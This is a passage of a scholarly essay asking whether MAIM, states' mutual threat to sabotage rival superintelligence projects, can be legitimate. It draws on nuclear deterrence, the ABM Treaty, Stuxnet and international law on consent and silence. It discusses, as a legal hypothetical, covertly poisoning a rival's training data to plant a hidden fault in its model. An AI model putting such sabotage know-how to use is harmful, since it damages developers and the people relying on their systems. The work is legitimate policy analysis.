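Simmons distinguishes acts that express consent from acts that merely "imply consent", and says philosophers since Locke have confused the two. An act may imply consent because it shows that the person would have consented if asked, or because it would be pointless unless the person were ready to consent. It may also imply consent by binding the person as if he had consented, as joining a baseball game may bind a player to accept the umpire's decisions.

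A state that rejects MAIM still has a reason to build above ground, since it is quicker and cheaper. The baseball case is more interesting, because a state that claims the power to sabotage others may owe them something in return. But that would be a duty of fairness based on the benefits the state takes, and it would need a separate argument. The remaining suggestion is that states would consent if asked.

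Hypothetical consent avoids the problems about silence and duress because it doesn't depend on anything states have done. But the answer depends on the conditions under which we imagine asking them. Suppose each of two rival states values a future it dominates at 1, a future its rival dominates at 0, and a shared future at 0.6. If one state has an 80% chance of winning an unrestrained race, it expects 0.8 from racing and will refuse a standoff that leads to the shared future. Its rival expects only 0.2 and will accept. If neither knew which was ahead, each would expect 0.5 from racing, and both would accept.

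These values are invented, and they leave out war and loss of control, both of which would make racing less attractive. But they show that whether the leading state "would consent" depends on whether we imagine it knowing that it leads. Someone who thinks it should ignore its lead is probably appealing to fairness, and would do better to say so. Jean Hampton argued that hypothetical consent implies a "Platonic conception of political authority", after Plato's view that exceptionally virtuous philosophers should rule. On this conception, authority depends on the quality of the rulers, and the imagined consent only draws attention to that quality.

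States that did not know their own position might also ask for something better than MAIM. Any of them could be the one whose harmless project a rival mistook for a dangerous one, so each would have reason to want a shared threshold, a way of checking the facts, and a chance to reply before anyone attacked. The minimal form of MAIM guarantees none of these. The thought experiment was meant to show that states would accept the existing standoff, but it may well show that they would accept only a reformed one.

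The philosopher David Estlund offers a bolder alternative in *Democratic Authority* (2008), which he calls normative consent. We already think that consent doesn't count when someone gives it under duress. Estlund suggests that a refusal doesn't count either if refusing is wrong. In his example, a plane has crashed and a flight attendant starts directing the passengers who can help the injured. One of them refuses to accept her authority. His refusal is wrong, so it has no effect, and she has authority over him just as if he had agreed.

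A defender of MAIM could similarly say that it would be wrong for a leading state to reject a check on its bid for dominance. That may be true, but a state can reject MAIM without bidding for dominance. It might propose inspections and an agreed halt instead, or harden its own projects and promise to leave its rivals' alone. Its refusal would be wrong only if MAIM were clearly better than such alternatives, or the only option available in time. The defender would have to show that MAIM is safe enough and its burdens fair, and that rivals would attack only for good reasons. These claims are about what states ought to accept, and the fact that their data centres are exposed doesn't support any of them.

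Even when someone is wrong to refuse consent, others are not always free to act without it. If I refuse to donate bone marrow that would save my brother's life, I may be acting wrongly, but the doctors still may not take it by force. Estlund's flight attendant gives instructions, whereas a maiming attack destroys someone else's property, so the example cannot justify the attack without a further argument.

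The crash also has only one flight attendant, whereas MAIM has several would-be enforcers. If five passengers each claimed the right to direct the rescue and gave conflicting orders, it would not be obvious whose orders it would be wrong to refuse.

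## Did nuclear rivals accept mutual vulnerability, and did that make it legitimate?

The Cold War seems to give MAIM's defenders an example of rivals agreeing to stay exposed to each other, which above-ground data centres do not. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nuclear states came to see deterrence as something they had to maintain deliberately. Missile defences threatened to upset it, so the superpowers protected their mutual vulnerability through the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. If the superpowers could turn their vulnerability into an accepted order, perhaps the AI powers can do the same, or are already doing it.

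This is broadly right about 1972. Whether it helps MAIM depends on what the superpowers accepted and how they went about accepting it.

### Why missile defences were a problem

MAD depends on weapons that can survive a surprise nuclear attack. A government has no reason to launch such an attack if enough of its enemy's missiles will survive to destroy it in return. Both superpowers therefore put missiles in submarines, which are hard to find, and in silos hardened against attack.

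Although missile defences only stop incoming missiles, a mediocre one mostly helps whoever strikes first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 95% of the other side's. The victim would have 50 left to fire back, which is enough to ruin any country. If the attacker has a defence that stops nine warheads in ten, only five get through, and a reckless leader in a crisis might think that bearable. The same defence would be nearly useless to a country that waited to be attacked, because 100 of the enemy's 1,000 warheads would still reach it. If both sides have such a defence, each has a reason to strike before the other does.

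The American defence secretary Robert McNamara said that when he explained this reasoning to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin in 1967, Kosygin indignantly replied that defence was moral and offence immoral. The Soviet Union was then building a defence around Moscow. Each country could already devastate the other, but they did not agree to remain mutually vulnerable until some years later.

### Vulnerability by treaty

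Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each party promised not to build a missile defence covering its whole territory. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with no more than 100 launchers in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. A hundred interceptors could do little against the thousands of warheads each side was deploying, so both populations stayed exposed.

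The parties stated their acceptance in the treaty, so nobody had to infer it from their deployments. President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow, and the US Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2. It required ratification by both countries and registration with the United Nations. It also provided for a review every five years and set up a joint commission where either side could raise ambiguous cases.

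Each side could also check on the other. The treaty relied on "national technical means of verification". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) explains that this phrase covered satellite reconnaissance. The parties promised not to interfere with each other's means of verification or use deliberate concealment to defeat them.

These provisions proved useful in the 1980s. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside could help to run a nationwide defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, far inside Siberia. The United States complained for years, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. MAIM concerns the same kind of situation, in which a state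 discovers that its rival is building something that could upset the balance between them. The United States could appeal to a rule, take the matter to a commission and watch the site by satellite, and it did not sabotage the radar.

The parties to the treaty gave up a form of protection, but they did not give each other permission to attack. One of the treaty's purposes, according to its preamble, was to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

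The treaty is therefore a good precedent for one part of the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend formal understandings in which states promise not to fortify their data centres, which would be much like the ABM Treaty. But MAIM also requires that a state be entitled to disable its rival's project, and the treaty contains no comparable right. Even if the AI powers signed an identical treaty, a maiming attack would need some other justification.

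### Leaving the treaty

Either party could withdraw from the ABM Treaty if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, but it had to give six months' notice and state what the events were. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, it notified Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty was stopping his government from protecting Americans against missiles from terrorists and rogue states. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

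In his *Response to the U.S. decision to withdraw from the ABM treaty* (2001), Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but acknowledged that the treaty gave each party the right to leave. He said the withdrawal did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia had long been able to penetrate missile defences. The Russian parliament was angrier, and voted 326 to 3 for a resolution that called the withdrawal "mistaken and destabilising", according to the Acronym Institute.

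If Putin was right, the United States was just as vulnerable to Russian missiles after June 2002 as before, but it no longer promised to remain so. Someone who looked only at the missiles would have seen no difference and could not have known whether the Americans accepted their vulnerability. It is also hard to see how a state could withdraw from a tacit version of MAIM, since there would be no clause to invoke and nobody to notify. If the state hardened its data centres, that might itself look like escalation.

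Limits on offensive weapons outlasted the ABM Treaty, but New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. According to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report, the president of the UN General Assembly said this left strategic arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

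For two decades after 2002, American governments said that their missile defences at home were meant for small attacks by countries such as North Korea, and that they relied on deterrence against Russia and China. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much more ambitious shield, since named Golden Dome, to defend the country against missiles from any adversary, including its strongest rivals. Russia and China jointly condemned the plan as destabilising. The plan shows that the American government is not content to be vulnerable, even though the shield may never work as intended and Americans will probably remain exposed to Russian missiles for a long time.

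### Satellites overhead

A defender of MAIM could reply that the superpowers also accepted some things without signing anything. Reconnaissance satellites are the best example, and they suit an argument about tacit acceptance better than the ABM Treaty, which both superpowers signed.

In May 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals. That August the United States recovered its first film from a spy satellite, which had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. The Soviet government called satellite reconnaissance espionage, and in 1962 it proposed a UN declaration condemning the practice. It had dropped this demand by the end of 1963. By then the Soviet Union had spy satellites of its own and had presumably found them useful. Neither the UN's declaration of principles on outer space in December 1963 nor the Outer Space Treaty of 1967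 banned reconnaissance. Neither government talked openly about its satellites, and no American president publicly confirmed that the United States had them until 1978.

The Soviet government knew what the Americans were doing, knew how to object and had objected, so its later silence was plausibly tacit acceptance. Today's AI powers, by contrast, have never protested against MAIM and then stopped.

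The superpowers also tolerated only a limited intrusion, since satellites photographed missile silos without affecting them. The Soviet Union never accepted spy planes in its airspace, even though they did much the same job. Both countries developed weapons that could destroy satellites, but neither used them against the other's. They had first protested against the satellites and then stopped objecting, and in 1972 they turned this restraint into a written promise not to interfere with each other's verification, which protected the satellites.

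MAIM's escalation ladder starts with espionage, and the history of satellites gives some support to that rung. It might even support the inspections that the MAIM proposal calls for and compares to the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed agreed flights by unarmed observation aircraft. It doesn't support the higher rungs, because states that accepted surveillance by their rivals did not thereby accept sabotage. Satellites helped keep the peace by letting each side see what the other had, so that neither had to act on its worst guess.

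### Washington and Beijing

The ABM Treaty bound the United States and the Soviet Union, but the rivals who matter most for MAIM are the United States and China. They have never had such a treaty, and American officials have argued for years over whether to admit that the two countries are mutually vulnerable.

Few dispute that the United States is vulnerable to Chinese nuclear retaliation. China has had missiles that can reach the continental United States since the early 1980s, and in recent years the Pentagon has put its stockpile at more than 600 warheads. The United States could not be sure of destroying them all in a first strike. Yet successive US administrations have declined to say officially that they accept this vulnerability as the basis of relations with China.

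Those who want the United States to acknowledge mutual vulnerability with China argue that it would lose nothing by doing so, because the vulnerability exists anyway. In 2009, a Council on Foreign Relations task force led by William Perry and Brent Scowcroft treated this vulnerability as a fact to manage, not a policy to choose or reject. Acknowledging it might also reassure China that the United States is not trying to disarm it, and so weaken the case for a larger Chinese arsenal.

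Opponents answer that the words would matter a great deal. China might conclude that the United States would be too frightened to intervene if China attacked Taiwan. Japan and other allies might begin to doubt American protection. Washington would also have given Beijing something it wants and gotten nothing in return.

Whoever is right, the dispute makes sense only if a country can be vulnerable without accepting it. If being vulnerable meant accepting it, the United States would have accepted China's deterrent decades ago and would have no acknowledgement left to withhold. Even an acknowledgement would fall short of what MAIM needs, because a government can admit that its rival is able to destroy its cities without conceding that the rival would be entitled to do so.

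Acceptance is even harder to infer from the facts in the case of AI. American and Chinese officials know roughly what nuclear missiles can do and have had forty years to think about it. If they haven't agreed about vulnerability to weapons they understand, a silent agreement about vulnerability to sabotage would be surprising.

### Is MAIM the reverse of MAD?

Mazarr thinks that MAIM and MAD are close to opposites, whereas the comparison so far has assumed that they are the same kind of arrangement. In his account, the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could gain by striking first. Each had a secure second strike, meaning forces that would survive an attack and retaliate. MAIM, in his view, would institutionalize the first strike. He admits that both superpowers explored weapons and plans for striking first, but thinks that their leaders always understood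 that large-scale nuclear strikes would be futile.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes the nuclear standoff in two ways. In one passage, nuclear rivals learn that attacking first could lead to their own destruction, which is the usual account of MAD. In another, they accept that a bold attempt to dominate everyone else risks "drawing a preemptive strike". The second account fits MAIM much better, but it is doubtful history, because both superpowers spent decades looking for an advantage and neither attacked the other to stop it.

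The nearest nuclear equivalent of a maiming attack would have been an attack on a rival's bomb programme before it succeeded. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither attack happened. China tested a bomb in 1964, and the United States came to tolerate another nuclear rival, as it had after the first Soviet test in 1949. Where states have bombed nuclear programmes, as in Iraq and Iran, the target could not do the same to the attacker. If the nuclear age set a precedent among great powers, it was against attacking a rival's programme.

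The two arrangements also differ over what states should protect. Under MAD it was stabilising to protect weapons and destabilising to protect cities, which is why the ABM Treaty let each side defend some of its missile silos. Hendrycks and colleagues treat data centres like silos when they recommend building them far from population centres, but like cities when they recommend leaving them exposed. There may be good reasons for both recommendations, since an attack on a remote building would kill fewer people. But those reasons have to be based on features of AI, because MAD's logic would favour protecting a silo.

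A defender of MAIM can avoid some of these objections by pointing to a real similarity. MAD made a nuclear first strike futile, and MAIM is supposed to make a race for dominance futile. But MAD succeeded only as long as nobody fired, whereas "Superintelligence Strategy" expects states to use the lower rungs of its escalation ladder. It recommends that they improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, partly because such attacks can do serious damage with little diplomatic fallout. A defender of MAIM therefore has to justify actual attacks, which a defender of MAD did not have to do while deterrence worked.

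Hendrycks and Khoja answered a version of this criticism before Mazarr wrote. They call the parallel with MAD "pedagogical" and say that the argument for MAIM rests on the particular features of AI. They find it unhelpful to test MAIM against MAD's assumptions, such as rational leaders and secure second strikes, and note that MAD has lasted even though reality often strained those assumptions.

This seems a good answer to someone who says that MAIM cannot work because it is unlike MAD, since the two could both work for different reasons. But if the case for MAIM does not depend on its resemblance to MAD, then whatever legitimacy nuclear deterrence acquired does not carry over to MAIM either.

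Hendrycks and Khoja do not claim that mutual vulnerability makes mutual assured AI malfunction legitimate. They use the nuclear case only to support their prediction that norms will adapt, asking readers to imagine how absurd mutual assured destruction would have sounded in 1930. It no doubt would have sounded absurd, but the superpowers took decades to adapt, through a war scare over Cuba and years of negotiation, and the resulting norms were against attacking. Norms might yet come to favour disrupting a rival's AI project, but nobody can rely on that acceptance before it exists.

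### What the rest of the world accepted

If the superpowers did fully accept their mutual vulnerability while the ABM Treaty lasted, that might have made the arrangement legitimate between the two of them, but it would not show that it was legitimate for everyone else, including the civilians whose deaths it threatened.

In 1996, the International Court of Justice addressed a closely related question from the UN General Assembly, which had asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court's advisory opinion, *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*, is authoritative but not binding.

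Some governments made an argument to the Court much like the one for MAIM. They said that by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states had accepted that five countries possessed nuclear weapons, and had thereby recognised that those countries might use them in some circumstances. They also cited the long practice of deterrence, saying that they had always reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in self-defence and that the only reason nobody had used them since 1945 was that the occasion had fortunately not arisen.

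The Court declined to give an opinion on deterrence itself, but it did give the practice some weight. It found that continued adherence to deterrence hindered a general ban that might have been emerging in customary law, which grows out of what states do in the belief that the law requires it. It also noted that when nuclear powers signed protocols to regional treaties, they reserved the right to use their weapons in certain cases, and the other parties did not object.

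The judges agreed unanimously that no rule of international law specifically authorises the threat or use of nuclear weapons. They also found, by eleven votes to three, that no rule comprehensively bans it. They split seven to seven on the central question, and President Mohammed Bedjaoui's casting vote decided it. The Court concluded that using or threatening to use nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether doing so would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

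Supporters and opponents of deterrence both voted against the central finding, so the even split did not divide the judges along those lines. Three of the seven who voted against it had also voted against the finding that there was no comprehensive ban, so they presumably thought the Court too lenient. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, also opposed the central finding, but he thought that some uses could be lawful.

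Bedjaoui and several judges who voted with him stressed that they were conceding little. Bedjaoui denied that the Court had left open the possibility of legality. Shi Jiuyong, the Chinese judge, wrote that law should regulate deterrence, which was a policy of certain states, and that a court that deferred to this policy would be making the law fit it. He added that the states practising deterrence were powerful but were a small part of a community of more than 185 legally equal members. Luigi Ferrari Bravo, the Italian judge, also denied that deterrence could create law.

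This is not encouraging for MAIM. The world's strongest states had practised nuclear deterrence openly for decades and written it into their alliances and treaty reservations, yet they got only an undecided answer about one extreme case. MAIM has no comparable record of practice. Its defenders will like the Court's words about survival, since they see superintelligence as a threat to survival too, but those words concern self-defence, which is a separate argument from acceptance. The Court also observed that it would be illegal to threaten force to make another state "follow or not follow certain political or economic paths". If sabotaging an AI industry counts as force, threatening to do so unless a rival slows its research looks uncomfortably close to that.

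The opposition to deterrence later led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in July 2017. The Netherlands voted against, and Singapore abstained. All the nuclear-armed states and most NATO members boycotted the talks, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Parties may not possess nuclear weapons or threaten to use them, so the treaty rules out deterrence as well as nuclear war.

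The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) now has 75 parties and 26 further signatories. Together they make up 101 of the world's 197 states, and none is nuclear-armed, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the parties' first review conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The conference adopted a political declaration by consensus, according to Arete News's *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026), but the declaration does not bind the nuclear-armed states.

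Deterrence also has the support of 33 "umbrella" states, which the Ban Monitor lists as relying on an ally's nuclear weapons. Together with the nine nuclear-armed states, they make up 42 states, about a fifth of the total, but they include China, India and the United States, and more than half of the world's people live in them. A defender of deterrence could fairly say that counting governments understates support for it. Still, deterrence does not have general acceptance eight decades after it began, since half the world's states have signed a treaty to outlaw it.

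The acceptance that mutual vulnerability did receive was conditional. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states gave up nuclear weapons while five kept theirs, and in return all the parties promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that states must conclude those negotiations as well as take part in them. They have not done so, and more than 12,000 warheads remain. In 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without consensus for the third time in a row.

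MAIM is also meant to be temporary. States without large AI programmes would have to trust that it will be, and many of them have been waiting since 1970 for the nuclear powers to disarm.

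## Does international law treat tolerated sabotage as accepted?

Unlike the superpowers, the AI powers have not accepted their vulnerability in writing. But international law does not always require this, and under the principle of acquiescence, a failure to protest can count as acceptance. Governments have tolerated a good deal of sabotage and have seldom taken their complaints to court. A defender of MAIM could say that they have come to accept sabotage, like spying, as something states do to each other.

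A government has a legal reason to protest only if someone has broken a rule, so the argument depends first on which rules a maiming attack would break.

### From spying to bombing

An attack by one state on another may break three rules of international law. Sovereignty gives a state authority over its own territory, so other states may not exercise power there without its permission. The principle of non-intervention forbids states from coercing one another over matters each is entitled to decide for itself, such as economic policy. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force. Which of these rules an attack breaks depends mostly on its effects. Secrecy makes little difference to that question, but it matters a great deal to how the victim's silence is interpreted.

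Espionage is the lowest rung of MAIM's ladder. No general treaty forbids it in peacetime, and the traditional view is that it does not in itself violate international law. That view is losing support for cyber espionage. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, reports that the African Union, on behalf of 55 states, considers it unlawful for a state to gain any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure in another state's territory, and that Austria has applied similar reasoning to industrial espionage.

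The law is least settled on covert disruption, which slows or spoils an AI project without visible damage. Kurosaki, a Japanese international lawyer, sorts governments into three camps. France and the African Union hold that the intrusion violates sovereignty whatever its effects. Japan and most Western states accept that sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace, but think an operation breaks it only if it causes physical damage, stops something from working, or interferes with functions that belong to government. Britain does not accept that a separate rule of sovereignty yet applies to cyber operations, and the United States has avoided committing itself.

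Suppose a rival secretly corrupts a developer's training data, giving its AI model a hidden fault. France would call this unlawful at once. Japan might be able to do so only when the fault came to light, possibly years later. Britain, which relies on the principle of non-intervention, would have trouble calling it unlawful at all, because nobody has forced a government to change its policy.

An overt cyberattack that does serious damage may also count as force. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* that a cyber operation can clearly amount to force if it physically harms people or property. A growing number of states also count operations that disable networks or delete data, if the harm is comparable to that of a conventional attack. A few, including Norway, would add severe economic harm, but Buchan thinks this goes too far because the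 ban on force is about violence. Writers also disagree over whether very minor force counts. A cyberattack that wrecked the machines in a data centre would therefore probably be a use of force. One that wiped out a nearly finished AI model might be, and one that delayed a company's work by a few weeks probably would not be.

Bombing another country's data centre is a use of force under any interpretation of the law. It is unlawful unless the Security Council has authorised it, the target country has consented, or the attacker is acting in self-defence, which is a separate argument.

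### The case for lawful sabotage

Two American law professors, Corn and Jensen, made the best legal case for the lower rungs before the term MAIM existed. Their *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023) considers whether the United States could lawfully interfere with the data that China uses to develop AI. They argue that such operations would be unlikely to amount to force, so the main obstacle is the principle of non-intervention, which forbids only coercion. Whether corrupting data is coercive depends on the attacker's aim. An operation intended to dictate China's actions might be coercive, but a carefully designed one might not. They find no rule that makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, and conclude that international law would not rule out some such operations, though they do not advocate them. They summarise their argument in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*.

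This conclusion fails if sovereignty already forbids the intrusion, as France and the African Union think it does. It also does not help justify the higher rungs. Corn and Jensen say that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States, and that in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention either.

MAIM is harder to defend on these terms than the operations they had in mind. A state that quietly slows a rival's research may want only to keep up. Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival to make it give up an intelligence recursion, which is a decision about the rival's own research and industry. Spelling out the escalation ladder, as Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend, would probably make the standoff more stable, but it would also make the coercion explicit, and attaching a demand to sabotage makes it look much more like prohibited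 intervention.

A defender could reply that a project which might endanger the whole world is not one country's own business. That is a reasonable ethical argument, but in law a subject usually stops being a country's own business when states make treaties about it, and they have made none about superintelligence.

Corn and Jensen also mention how often states have sabotaged each other outside war, but a long history of sabotage doesn't show that states accept it. One of their examples is the Black Tom explosion of 1916, when German agents blew up munitions in New York harbour before the United States had entered the First World War. The Americans pursued Germany for compensation, a claims commission found Germany responsible in 1939, and the last payment arrived in 1979.

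### States with something to protect

Kurosaki thinks AI is changing what governments want from the law. For years, Britain and the United States avoided a strict rule of sovereignty in cyberspace because it would have made many of their own intelligence operations unlawful. Now they want to protect their AI systems from such operations. Britain describes its AI computing infrastructure as a critical strategic asset. An American executive order of June 2026 directs federal agencies to prioritize defending AI systems against cyberattack. Both governments have signed the Pax Silica declaration, an American initiative with 24 signatories, which commits them to protecting sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control".

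Neither government has yet said which rule of international law an intruder would break. If a foreign state stole or corrupted an American AI model, the United States could impose sanctions or indict the hackers, but under its current legal position it would struggle to show that the intrusion was illegal, which is the paradox Kurosaki's title refers to.

It may also be the closest thing to legal acceptance of MAIM. A government that refuses to endorse a rule because it wants to be free to break into other countries' networks leaves those countries free to do the same. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese project without causing physical damage and said that no rule forbade this, it could hardly call the same act illegal if China did it.

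Still, only the United States would be accepting such operations, and only mild ones. China has championed "cyber sovereignty" since 2015, and in October 2025 it publicly accused the US National Security Agency of breaking into its national time centre. American officials have complained loudly about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that hacked into American infrastructure without doing immediate damage. Kurosaki believes that the law is moving towards the French and African view, and that AI may speed this up. He may be too confident, since he acknowledges that states do not make customary law by majority vote and that the United States and Britain have not changed their positions. But none of his evidence suggests that the law is moving towards greater tolerance of sabotage.

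### When silence counts

States' silence about an act matters only if the act would otherwise be unlawful, because a lawful act doesn't need their acquiescence. For otherwise unlawful acts, the question is whether states have tolerated them so consistently that customary law now permits them.

After considering governments' comments, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). Under Conclusion 10(3), states' failure to react to a practice over time may be evidence that they accept it as law, but only if they were able to react and the circumstances called for it. A state is able to react only if it has had enough time and either knows about the practice or can be assumed to know because the practice is so public. Circumstances usually call for a reaction when the practice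 harms the state's own interests or rights. These conditions exclude silences unrelated to whether the practice is lawful.

The commentary refers to a dispute between Britain and Norway in which silence had legal effect. In the nineteenth century Norway began to measure its territorial waters, by published decree, from straight lines between points on its rocky coast, which closed large areas to foreign fishing boats. Britain was a great naval power with fishermen in the area, but it did not object for more than sixty years. After it did, the International Court of Justice held in 1951 that Norway could rely on this long toleration.

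Norway had acted openly and claimed a right to act as it did. States that use force do not always do so. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq, said so, and claimed self-defence. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria, but did not officially acknowledge it until 2018. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor, and almost no other government commented. Governments probably did not protest in 2007 because nobody had made a legal claim for them to reject and hardly anyone wanted to discuss the matter, rather than because the law on bombing reactors had changed since 1981.

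Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019), in *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, warn against reading too much into silence in cases like this. States cannot comment on everything other states do, so silence is normal. They found that scholars who treat silence as legally significant in debates about force usually do so to support a wider right to use force. They also catalogued more than 400 occasions between 1945 and 2018 on which governments told the Security Council, as the Charter requires, that they had acted in self-defence. The UN did not routinely pass these messages on to its other members, so some may have been silent because they did not know there was anything to object to. The three scholars conclude that only certain kinds of "qualified silence" may have legal effects, and that nobody should lightly presume them.

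### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known case of one state secretly disabling another's strategic technology, and the closest to mutual assured AI malfunction. The malicious software, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged perhaps a thousand of the machines Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. Journalists have reported in detail that the United States and Israel were responsible, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically destroyed equipment, but no state has called it one, according to the Lieber Institute summary.

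A defender of MAIM could reasonably argue that states have perhaps quietly accepted that they may sabotage a dangerous programme. Stuxnet harmed Iran's interests seriously enough to call for a reaction, yet even Iran did not call it a use of force. States have also had plenty of time to object, since the attack has been public knowledge for sixteen years.

Iran's reticence does not show that it accepted the sabotage of its centrifuges as lawful. During the attack, its engineers apparently did not know why the machines kept breaking, and a state cannot acquiesce in an attack it mistakes for a fault. Afterwards, Iran had non-legal reasons to say little. It was publicly playing down the damage, could not prove who was responsible, and was under UN sanctions for the programme that had been attacked. President Ahmadinejad said only that enemies had caused problems with a limited number of centrifuges.

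Iran was not entirely silent either. In 2011 the head of its civil defence organisation blamed the United States and Israel for Stuxnet and said the attackers should be held legally responsible. In 2020 the general staff of Iran's armed forces declared that cyber operations causing widespread and grave material damage are a use of force. Many other governments have since accepted that cyber operations causing physical damage can be a use of force. Under the 2018 conclusions, an express statement about the law is much clearer evidence than a failure to protest. It would therefore be odd to infer from states' silence about Stuxnet that they accept what they have since described in general terms as unlawful.

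A practice becomes customary law only if states follow it with a sense of legal right or obligation, and the commentary adds that a secret practice cannot contribute to custom until other states know of it. The governments behind Stuxnet have never claimed a right to do what they did, so other states had no legal claim to accept, even if they were all content with the sabotage.

Sabotage of AI would be still harder to fit into this framework. Broken centrifuges are at least visibly broken, but AI projects often fail or disappoint for ordinary reasons, so a government might never learn that a rival had caused the failure. MAIM may not need attribution to deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but a state that keeps its role in an attack deniable does almost nothing to establish a right to attack.

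### Consent as a legal defence

Acquiescence concerns what states have tolerated in general. A state accused of sabotage might instead argue that the victim itself had agreed to it. Under article 20 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state does not wrong another if the other validly consented to the act and the act stays within the limits of that consent.

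Under the Commission's commentary, a state must actually have expressed its consent, and it is not enough to presume that it would have agreed if asked. Conduct can sometimes express consent, however. In 1910 the Indian nationalist Vinayak Savarkar escaped from a British ship at Marseille, and a French gendarme helped the British to recapture him. An arbitral tribunal held that France had implicitly consented to the arrest. This is about as favourable a precedent as a defender of MAIM could find, but it offers only limited support. The gendarme took part in the act to which France was said to have consented, whereas a government that builds a data centre within reach of its rivals is not helping them to attack it.

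Consent covers only the conduct a state has agreed to. In the Commission's example, a state that lets another's commercial aircraft fly over it has not agreed to flights carrying troops. By the same reasoning, a state that tolerated espionage would not have agreed to sabotage. A state that says nothing after an attack may, at most, lose its right to claim compensation for that attack. The Commission treats this as a waiver, under a different article, and it does not permit later attacks.

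Under Article 26, no defence, including consent, can also excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states may not agree to set it aside. The usual examples include the bans on genocide, slavery and aggression. Lawyers disagree over whether every unlawful use of force breaks a peremptory norm or only the gravest uses do, so it is unclear how much sabotage the article covers. It would probably cover a major bombing campaign against another country's AI industry, but not a minor cyber intrusion.

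A government can still sometimes allow foreign forces to bomb something on its territory. In 2014 Iraq invited other countries to attack the Islamic State there. Lawyers generally say that force a government genuinely wants is not force against its state, so the ban doesn't apply and needs no exception. This explanation doesn't fit MAIM, because the target state would be trying to stop the attack. A state's silence certainly could not authorise such an attack in advance, though whether a treaty could is a further question.

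Consent must also be free. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by unlawful force, and the Commission uses the rules on treaties as a guide to other kinds of consent. It cites Germany's annexation of Austria in 1938. The Nuremberg Tribunal found that Austria had not consented, and that any consent would have been coerced and so would not have excused the annexation.

Article 52 does not expressly cover economic or political pressure. A group of developing countries wanted it to at the conference that drew up the Convention, but Western governments resisted, and the conference settled for a separate declaration condemning such pressure. An agreement that China extracted by threatening to bomb American data centres would therefore be void, while one extracted by threatening only mild covert disruption might survive. Since MAIM's ladder includes physical strikes, the validity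 of a tacit agreement that rested on the whole ladder would be doubtful.

### Does it help that everyone does it?

If the United States had sabotaged Chinese projects for years, it could still have a valid legal claim when China sabotaged an American one, even if it got little sympathy. There is some support in law for the view that a state that sabotages others is in a poor position to complain of being sabotaged, even if it never consented. Under certain treaties, one party need not perform its obligations if the other does not. Some lawyers also hold that a claimant must come to court with "clean hands". The International Law Commission considered both ideas and declined to include either in its list of defences. It thought that the first belonged only to particular kinds of mutual obligation, and noted that courts had rarely applied the second.

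The most famous test of this kind of argument is the Nuremberg trial of Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines in the Second World War. The prosecution accused him of sinking merchant ships without warning, in violation of a 1936 naval protocol. His lawyer obtained a written statement from Admiral Chester Nimitz that American submarines had waged unrestricted warfare in the Pacific from the first day of their war with Japan. The Tribunal also had a British order of May 1940 to sink all vessels on sight in the Skagerrak, the strait between Norway and Denmark.

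The Tribunal did not hold Dönitz guilty over attacks on armed British merchant ships, but it found that he had violated the protocol by having neutral ships sunk without warning in the zones Germany had declared. Because of the British and American practice, it did not count these breaches toward his sentence of ten years in prison, which was for other crimes.

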